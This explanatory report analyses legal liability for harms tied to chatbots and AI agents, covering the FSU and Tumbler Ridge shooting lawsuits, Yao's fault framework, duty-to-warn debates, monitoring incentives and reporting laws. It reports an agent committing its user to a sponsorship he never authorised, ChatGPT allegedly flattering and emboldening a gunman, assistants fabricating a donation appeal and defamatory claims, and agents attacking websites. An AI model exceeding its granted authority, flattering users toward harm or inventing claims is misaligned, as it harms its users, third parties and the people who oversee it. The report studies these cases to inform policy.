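The gunman's deliberate crime may break the chain of causation between ChatGPT's replies and Chabba's death. But under the *Restatement*, a crime doesn't break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock shares the blame for a burglary, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

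Foreseeability therefore depends largely on how specifically a court describes the risk. OpenAI could easily foresee that some user would one day plan a shooting, but whether it could foresee this one is in dispute. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could predict the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but points out that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

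Joshi must also show that ChatGPT made a difference. Reason calls it silly to imagine that the shooting depended on ChatGPT, since a basic internet search would have provided the same information. Joshi's complaint calls ChatGPT's defects a "substantial factor" in the attack, a phrase Ayanian finds in California's test for causation.

The argument about internet searches is strong against individual replies from ChatGPT. According to the complaint itself, the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman went back to his car for a handgun, so ChatGPT's instructions about the shotgun probably didn't contribute to any death. A student could also have guessed that the student union was busy at lunchtime.

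Joshi makes a broader claim that the argument doesn't address. She alleges that ChatGPT flattered a lonely young man for months, which a search engine doesn't do, and emboldened him to act. She also alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 about how GPT-4o engaged with users. Ayanian describes an earlier lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Solberg to kill his mother and then himself. OpenAI disputes this picture, saying in Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) that its models repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen in two shootings to seek support, including from mental health professionals. Experiments on sycophancy make Joshi's account plausible, as they do James Gates's claims, but they can't prove what happened to a particular user.

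If OpenAI were liable, a jury might still blame the gunman almost entirely. In most Florida negligence cases, each defendant pays only its own share. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which involved a customer shot by an unknown attacker in a store's parking lot, Florida's highest court refused to let the negligent businesses reduce their share by blaming the attacker. Suppose the damages were $10 million and a jury found the gunman 95% at fault and OpenAI 5%. Ordinarily OpenAI would pay $500,000, but under the *Merrill* rule it could have to pay the full amount. Florida has since changed the rule for lawsuits about security on someone's premises, and it isn't clear how its courts would treat a chatbot.

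### The Florida lawsuits so far

Joshi filed her lawsuit in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. News4Jax (2026) reports that the suit also includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which usually involves giving something dangerous, such as a car, to a person likely to misuse it. She is suing Phoenix Ikner for battery. He has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, according to Martin of the Associated Press.

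Joshi claims that ChatGPT could connect Ikner's conversations. As evidence, she notes that days before the attack it mentioned that he had recently become a Christian. This doesn't show that it could also retrieve what he had said about school shootings.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, according to Law360, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Proof that nobody at OpenAI knew would be close to a complete defense in a murder prosecution, but the jury in a negligence case can also consider whether OpenAI would have known if it had taken reasonable care. OpenAI designed the system that selected which conversations its staff would see, so its lack of knowledge could result from the carelessness Joshi alleges. OpenAI's defense would still be stronger if the gunman's most alarming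 messages came too late for anyone to act on.

At least one survivor has also sued. Reese Gourley filed a federal lawsuit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

Florida's lawsuit, filed on June 1, relies mainly on consumer-protection law. It has ten counts and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of designing and marketing ChatGPT negligently, failing to warn Floridians of its dangers, misrepresenting its safety and creating a public nuisance. A state can show that a company misled its customers without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, which avoids Joshi's hardest problem. But penalties in such a case would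 normally go to the state, so the families might receive very little even if Florida wins.

In September, Florida asked for a temporary order halting OpenAI's development work, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, attempts to hack government websites, and the collection of children's data (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The incidents Florida cites may show that OpenAI struggles to control its models, but they are little help in judging its responsibility for what ChatGPT told one user in 2025.

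No court has publicly ruled on who should pay for the shooting. The only reported ruling in the state's case came in September, when a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the case is now before a court in Highlands County. News coverage up to mid-October 2026 reported no decision on the temporary order or on OpenAI's request to dismiss Joshi's case.

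### Defenses based on the output

Section 230 protects OpenAI only if someone else provided the content of ChatGPT's replies, and the law treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider. Joshi expects OpenAI to raise this defense and argues that it doesn't apply, because ChatGPT reasons and converses instead of passively storing what others post, and because OpenAI is responsible for the information used to train it.

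The defense fits some replies better than others. If a chatbot copies a building's opening hours from a web page, the person who wrote the page provided them. But only Dana's assistant provided the matching donor. Many replies fall between these, combining facts from several sources into an answer for one user, and courts haven't settled how Section 230 applies to them.

Companies can raise a separate defense under the First Amendment, which can protect their own speech. In the best-known dispute, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment prohibits holding media and technology companies liable for allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University (2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, according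 to Garcia's (2025) Senate testimony. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organization, supported an appeal on that question.

There are good reasons to protect at least some output. Users have an interest in receiving lawful information, even if a model may have no opinions of its own. A company that could owe millions for a true statement about a gun or a medicine might refuse to answer hunters and nurses too. But many of the safeguards Joshi wants don't suppress any fact or opinion. OpenAI could tell people when the student union is busy and still send a conversation about killing people to a human reviewer. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

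This defense could also make intent matter again. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, which OpenAI has not done. If courts treated ChatGPT's replies like a book, the families suing OpenAI might have to prove something close to that intent, which negligence law does not otherwise require.

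Under California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability just by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither Dana nor the fundraising website could rely on that argument. Both could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore doesn't decide how to divide responsibility between them, which is the problem Yao tries to solve.

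### Yao's framework

Yao classifies each harmful step by who planned it, then matches it to rules courts already use for people who work together.

| Who plans | Example | Legal rule | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step (tool use) | A search query | Product defects and warnings | The user, or the developer if the tool is defective |
| The user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
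| The AI advises and the user acts | A lawyer's brief with invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The user, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| The AI abandons the user's goal (autonomous drift) | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

*Adapted from Yao. The last column simplifies.*

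Under the control test, liability depends on whether the person who ordered a job also controlled how it was done. An employer who has that control is generally liable for an employee's careless work, while a customer who hires an independent contractor and asks only for a result is generally not liable for the contractor's. A user who gives an AI agent a goal and leaves the rest to it is more like the customer.

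Yao compares a user who gets advice from an AI to a doctor who relies on a radiologist. The doctor must question a reading that is obviously wrong but can't question what the radiologist conceals. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and they kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. In Yao's view, the lawyers are mainly responsible if the system labels its citations as unverified, but the developer may share liability if the system presents invented citations as search results.

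"Frolic and detour" comes from cases about employees who depart from their assigned work. A delivery driver's employer is usually still liable for an accident during a coffee stop, but usually not for one during a weekend trip to the beach. In Yao's terms, an AI that abandons the user's goal has gone on a "computational frolic", so the user is not responsible for what it does.

These comparisons explain better why a user shouldn't pay than why a developer should. A human contractor or runaway driver is personally liable for the harm, but an AI agent has no money. Yao assigns the agent's share of the liability to the company that built or deployed it, arguing that the company gave it dangerous abilities without limits. The contractor rule doesn't establish that the company should pay, though that may be fair. The victim still has to prove a defective design or careless deployment.

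### The Davos case

Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs when he had asked only for a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Yao's four questions apply to the log as follows:

1. *Did a human set an overall objective?* Yes. Heyneman wanted access to the event.
2. *Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful one?* Yes. The agent contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with one of them, and agreed to sponsor it as a way in.
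3. *Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?* This depends on records that aren't public. Permission to send messages doesn't imply permission to promise $31,000.
4. *Did it cross a high-risk line without confirmation?* Yes. It made a large financial commitment while Heyneman slept.

The second answer matters most in classifying the case. Because the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's own goal, this is joint planning, even though he never authorized the sponsorship. If the agent had bought itself more computing power instead, nothing would connect the purchase to Davos, and Yao would call it drift. The fourth answer doesn't affect the category, but it shows that the agent should have asked first.

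The developer or deployer could then be liable for leaving out a spending cap or an approval step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to pay, a court could reduce his compensation. If it found him 25% at fault, he would recover about 3,000 of the nearly 4,000 euros he lost.

The case illustrates the questions well but would be difficult to litigate. American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims when the only loss is financial. The organizers might also have had a contract claim against Heyneman, which would depend on whether they reasonably believed that the agent could make commitments on his behalf. His claim against the agent's provider might depend mostly on the terms he accepted when he signed up.

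### A user who wanted the harm

The framework works best for people like Heyneman, who didn't want what happened. Suppose Dana does want a fraud but doesn't want to write it herself. She gives an agent access to the shelter's website and mailing list, tells it to raise $15,000 by Friday, and goes to bed hoping it will lie. The agent invents Biscuit and publishes the page.

Another Dana might give the same instruction and be horrified by the result. Yao's questions would have the same answers for both Danas: a lawful goal, a connected chain of steps, permission to publish, and no confirmation. The control test would therefore point donors towards the website's owner or the developer either way, and the dishonest Dana would benefit from her silence.

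Tort law already distinguishes the two. A person who sets out to cause harm is liable for it and can't avoid liability by getting a contractor to do the work. Yao would hold a user responsible for controlling or knowingly approving the means, but hoping for a lie is neither control nor approval. The difficulty arises because Yao treats the search for anyone's mental state as a dead end. That search is often hard, but a court could add a fifth question, whether the user knew or expected that the agent would probably use harmful means. The evidence might be a previous campaign in which the agent lied and Dana kept the money, a message to a friend, or what she did when she woke up and saw the page.

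Yao's main safeguard has a similar limit. An agent would have to describe any high-risk act and get the user's approval before doing it. Heyneman would have refused the sponsorship, but the dishonest Dana could click "approve". The approval step might still deter her, since far more people in the die-roll experiments asked for honesty when cheating required them to specify the false reports themselves. If it didn't, the donors could use her approval as excellent evidence.

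The Florida shooting also fits the framework poorly. Ikner's questions resemble the search queries that Yao treats as tool use. If the replies were instead advice that he acted on, the rules about bad advice would help Joshi little, because they mainly protect people who rely on false or misleading information, and nobody has suggested that the student union hours ChatGPT gave were wrong. Joshi would be left with ordinary claims of negligence and defective design, which Yao's framework leaves largely unchanged.

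### Who should bear the risk of open-ended instructions?

There is a good case for holding the company that provides an AI agent responsible when a user sets a goal and the agent chooses a harmful way to reach it. The company decides whether the agent can spend money or publish without asking. It also learns about recurring failures sooner than most of its customers. It can spread the cost of harm through its prices, whereas a single incident could bankrupt a small shelter that uses the agent.

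The case against is that users would have less reason to be careful. Some would leave instructions vague because someone else would pay, and careful users would face higher prices and constant requests for approval. The company that trained a model may also know nothing about a payment tool that a separate deployer connected to it, and the deployer is usually better placed to set a spending limit.

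A sensible rule would base liability on what the user could have expected. If the agent uses a harmful means that an ordinary user wouldn't anticipate, the deployer should be liable, or the developer if the flaw was in the model. More of the liability should shift to the user once they have seen the agent use that means before, or have approved it after a clear warning. A user who wanted the harm should be liable for all of it. The victim might still recover damages from a careless company, but the company should then be able to recover the money from the user.

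Yao reaches a similar result for users who switch off approvals. An informed and specific choice to let an agent act alone can increase the user's share of the fault, but permission to send replies automatically doesn't cover making up defamatory claims about a stranger. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the operator had both assembled and deployed the agent, so there was no separate deployer to blame for the missing review. Shambaugh would also have to identify the operator before he could collect anything.

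### Strict liability, fault or insurance

Some scholars think courts should stop trying to reconstruct these interactions. According to Yao, the legal scholar David Vladeck argues that advanced AI fits the usual assumptions about principals and agents so badly that strict liability may be the only stable rule. A company would pay for harm caused by its system even if it had been careful. Victims would not need a log that the company controls, and companies would have a reason to look for precautions that no jury would have thought of.

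Strict liability without any need to prove a defect is attractive when an agent deletes a stranger's files by itself, but less so when a user commits a crime with accurate information. It could also make developers insure the public against their most dishonest customers. If Theo lies to an assistant about his van's mileage and it writes the ad, the developer could have to compensate the buyer for a lie it couldn't have detected.

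Fault-based liability avoids this, because Theo would pay and a careful developer would not. It also gives users and companies a reason to take precautions. But it is slow and expensive, and it depends on evidence about who did what. Yao prefers it but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence really is unavailable. If the evidence is missing because the company kept poor logs, Yao would let the court hold that against the company.

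Insurance could pay victims sooner. Suppose that one in 100,000 tasks given to agents causes an accidental loss averaging $20,000. A charge of 20 cents a task would cover the losses, before administrative costs, and a case like the Davos sponsorship would not need a trial. Yao notes that insurers already sell AI liability policies to small businesses and suggests that they could charge less for systems with approval steps and good logs. If everyone paid the same price, careless companies would have little reason to improve.

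Private insurance is a poor way to compensate victims of deliberate harm, because liability policies generally exclude injuries the policyholder meant to cause. A fraudster's policy probably wouldn't repay Dana's donors, and a gunman is unlikely to have enough money to compensate anyone. A public compensation fund could pay such victims without anyone having to establish who planned what. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless the fund recovered the money from offenders and careless companies.

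## What should be recorded, checked and reported?

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read Phoenix Ikner's messages before the Florida shooting. OpenAI's staff did review the account of another ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company closed her account but did not tell the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

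OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

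On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in San Francisco on September 2. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes these claims about Lehane and Altman "on information and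 belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove.

In a statement to Bond, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no role. He disputes who made the decision and why, but doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral, which would be better evidence of what OpenAI knew.

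Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the new suits also accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". This echoes the *Restatement*'s rule on people who knowingly help a wrongdoer. This claim is harder to prove than carelessness, because a company that bans a user has at least tried to stop helping her.

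OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province has filed its own suit in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Without those messages, the public can't judge whether she described a plan or only a fascination with violence. According to one of the April suits, the system flagged her for "gun violence activity and planning", but that phrase may be the name of a category covering both.

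OpenAI has since changed several practices. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI makes a referral. Few people planning violence would tell a chatbot all three. O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted in Digital Journal, say that OpenAI tells banned users they can open a new account with a different email address.

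The timing of the new criteria matters. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining them "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria still has old cases that would now qualify, and someone could review them. After OpenAI had left similar questions unanswered, Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. Solomon later said that OpenAI would recheck its past cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

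### The duty to protect

People are not usually liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime. The best-known American exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a psychiatric patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

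In 1976, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is likely to seriously hurt an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies when the therapist misses a danger that they "should determine". In California, therapists can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that have recognized neither.

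Lior supports a limited version of this duty for AI companies, because they may have special knowledge of a threat and be able to act on it. A claim based on the duty would also be ordinary negligence, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. And American AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a warning would be a smaller breach. This last argument is the weakest, because people tell chatbots about their marriages and illnesses and may not expect strangers to read what they wrote, even without a strong privacy law.

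Lior also describes the main difficulties. Even trained clinicians are poor at predicting violence, and a content reviewer has never met the user. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients. Many violent conversations name no victim, so it is unclear whom the company should warn. Reporting a threat also may not prevent violence. In *Tarasoff*, the police had been told about Poddar and released him.

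In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) opposes lowering the threshold for reports to the police. He warns that a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch their users, and that the same reasoning would extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their criteria for reporting people and the number of reports they make each year. Publishing the criteria would have let critics challenge OpenAI's old threshold before anyone died. Yearly totals would be less useful, because they can't show whether any one decision was right.

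In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior suggests a duty that arises only when a system flags a user and a human reviews the case. Van Rootselaar's account would qualify, but that of Jonathan Gavalas, another of Lior's examples, might not. Gavalas killed himself after what his father's lawsuit calls a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the suit, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. If no human read the flags, Google would have avoided the duty by ignoring them. The words "should determine" in *Tarasoff* would close this gap by covering flags that a careful company would have read.

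### How many harmless users would be reported?

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in one country, and five of them plan an attack in a given year and mention it in their chats. A detector flags four of the five. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users, or about 10,000 people.

Human reviewers can remove most of these mistakes. Suppose they use flexible criteria and report three of the four real planners and 2% of the harmless users. If they instead reported only people who had mentioned a target, a means and a time, they would report one planner and 0.1% of the harmless users.

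| Who gets reported | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Those who meet flexible criteria | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Those who mention target, means and time | 1 | 10 | 9% |

*All figures are invented.*

Even the strictest criteria would flag ten people wrongly for each one flagged correctly. The flexible criteria would identify two more planners but lead to mistaken reports about 190 more people, none of whom would ever hurt anyone. A report might lead to a polite phone call for one of them and armed officers at the door for another.

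The best argument for accepting such odds is that the police may know things the company doesn't. Suppose officers learn that a reported user recently threatened a classmate, and that planners are 20 times as likely as harmless users to have done so. The chance that the user is planning an attack then rises from 1.5% to about 23%. A report with a 1.5% chance of being right can therefore justify checking existing police records, but not forcing entry to the user's home.

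### Four ways to get better evidence

Companies could also collect better evidence in the first place. Four measures would help with different parts of the problem.

**Tamper-evident logs.** Yao includes detailed logging in his proposed standard for a "Reasonable Agent". To make a log tamper-evident, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so the change will show if the company has already given the latest hash to an outsider.

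Such a log could prove that nobody edited Dana's messages after a donor complained. It would not show what she meant by them or reveal a message that the company left out at the start. The hashes cost almost nothing, but storing the conversations securely and answering requests for them costs money. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the company keeps chats it would otherwise delete. It could instead keep only the hashes and leave the text with the user. Dana could then prove that her copy was genuine, but if she were dishonest she could delete it and say she had lost it.

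**Confirmation before consequential steps.** An agent that asks a specific question before it spends money, publishes a page or deletes a file produces good evidence of what the user knew. If Dana clicks "yes" to "Publish the appeal?", that shows very little about what she knew. If the question is "Publish an appeal about Biscuit, who is not in the shelter's records?", she would find it hard to deny knowing that Biscuit was not in the records. But the agent can ask that only if it has checked the records. Yao's standard would also require agents to verify that their steps stay within the limits they were given.

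This measure collects little private information but makes agents less useful. Sebastian Heyneman's agent would have had to wait until morning to agree to the sponsorship, which would have been a minor inconvenience. An agent that asked 60 questions a day, at ten seconds each, would take up ten minutes of its user's time. Frequent confirmations are also weaker evidence than rare ones, because by the sixtieth question a click would be a poor sign that the user had read anything.

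**Reviewing a user's activity across sessions** gives the best evidence of purpose, as the misuse investigations showed. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers already consider a flagged user's behavior over time.

If reviewers spent two hours on the history of each of the 10,000 flagged users in the example, at $50 an hour, the year's work would cost a modest $1 million. But strangers would read months of the private lives of 10,000 people, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers would also miss anyone who started again under another name, as Van Rootselaar did. Linking accounts reliably might require everyone to prove their identity, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone hiding from a violent partner.

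As each step is added to a plan, an assistant could record who suggested it, what prompted it and whether the other party accepted it. This takes less work than reconstructing the history later with a tool like CoTrace. The record would show that the assistant proposed Biscuit and that Dana let him stay.

The labels would come from a model whose developer might be a defendant, so investigators would need the original messages to check them. A user who only hinted at the harmful step would still look innocent. Labeling would also discourage people from thinking aloud. Dana might want to consider a bad idea before rejecting it, and she would be less willing to do so if the assistant kept a list of every idea she had considered.

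For agents that can spend money or publish, confirmation provides the most evidence with the least intrusion. A chatbot that only talks may have no consequential step to confirm. Of the four measures, only review across sessions could have given OpenAI much more evidence of what Van Rootselaar intended.

### The incentive not to look

The Tumbler Ridge suits depend on OpenAI's own monitoring, which led to a flag, a review and, allegedly, a recommendation that the company overruled. A company with no detector would have had none of these. Lior cautions that a broad duty to warn could lead companies to stop monitoring, because the duty wouldn't apply to what they don't know about.

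A simple comparison shows when this would pay. Looking for dangerous users is cheaper for a company if:

cost of looking + (*m* × damages) < *n* × *q* × damages

Here *n* is the number of users who go on to hurt someone, *m* is the number of those whom the company notices but wrongly decides not to report, and *q* is the chance that a court would hold the company liable for a user it never looked for. Suppose that looking costs $20 million, damages are $30 million a case, *n* is 5 and *m* is 1. If the company looks, and pays nothing for the other four users, its total cost is 20 + 30 = $50 million. If it doesn't look, it expects to pay 5 × 30 × *q* = 150*q* million dollars. A company that cared only about money would therefore look only if *q* were above one third.

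Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, now that the danger is well known. That would raise *q*, but a company can't be sure courts will do so. Lawmakers could change the calculation in three ways.

A safe harbor would protect a company that followed a set procedure in good faith, even if its reviewers guessed wrong. This makes review less risky and encourages companies to keep honest notes, but they might follow the procedure on paper and stop thinking. It also matters who writes the procedure. Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. If OpenAI only had to follow its own rules, a threshold it has since abandoned might protect it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. A safe harbor should therefore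 require a standard written by someone outside the company.

If a company has lost records it should have kept, a court can draw an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the records would have hurt the company's case. This raises *q* for companies that choose not to know. American federal courts use the inference sparingly. For lost electronic records, the party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them for a lawsuit and must have meant to deprive the other side of them, so routine deletion before any dispute would not trigger it. Yao would hold poor logging against a company more readily. If courts applied the inference too broadly, companies would keep every record forever, so the rule needs a time limit.

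Under Canada's Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, social media companies that block content that incites violence would have to preserve it for a year after blocking it and then generally destroy it, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. The same approach could apply to conversations that a chatbot company has flagged.

Mandatory monitoring would remove the choice. It would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, but it would also make surveillance a condition of using a chatbot. Al-Sibai reports that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned chats and might refer some users to the police. In the United States, a company that searched messages on the government's orders might count as the government's agent. Defendants could then challenge the evidence under the Fourth Amendment, which limits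 government searches.

According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would not require services to look proactively for all harmful content, and a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. These guidelines would partly meet the Government of British Columbia's (2026) call for clear reporting thresholds across the country.

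A chatbot would also have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. The interruption could provide evidence too, because a user who dismissed it and resumed planning would have shown more about their purpose than one who was never challenged. The requirement would not apply to a user like Ikner, who states no such intention in the published excerpts.

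Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to disclose any criteria they use for sending chats to the RCMP. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that companies would respond by sending too many chats. The fear is reasonable, since the maximum fine is 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). But the requirement is to disclose criteria, so a company that sent no chats to the RCMP could comply by saying so.

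The best combination is probably a safe harbor for companies that meet an outside standard and an adverse inference against those that fail to keep flagged conversations for a fixed period. Companies would then have an incentive to look for problems and disclose what they found, and nobody would have to read every chat.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or deciding who gets credit, to record events automatically. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The rule was originally due to start applying to most of these systems on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rule would miss most of the conversations discussed here because,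 as Geist notes, the Act does not treat general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, which can include a death that an AI system indirectly led to. A single conversation could arguably count, but only after someone had died and the developer had connected the death to the conversation.

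Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
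| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The other kinds of incident involve stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer.

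The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified. By Harrison Dupré's count, the shooter killed eight people and wounded 27, and she did it herself with guns. SB 53 requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This resembles a *Tarasoff* duty, but a chat about shooting classmates would not trigger it because the chat would not be a critical safety incident.

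The New York and Illinois laws also address large-scale dangers, and neither creates a general duty to report a user who seems to be planning a crime. Illinois's auditors could find that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, but they would have no particular reason to open Dana's chat. No one else would have a reason to open it until a donor asked to meet Biscuit.
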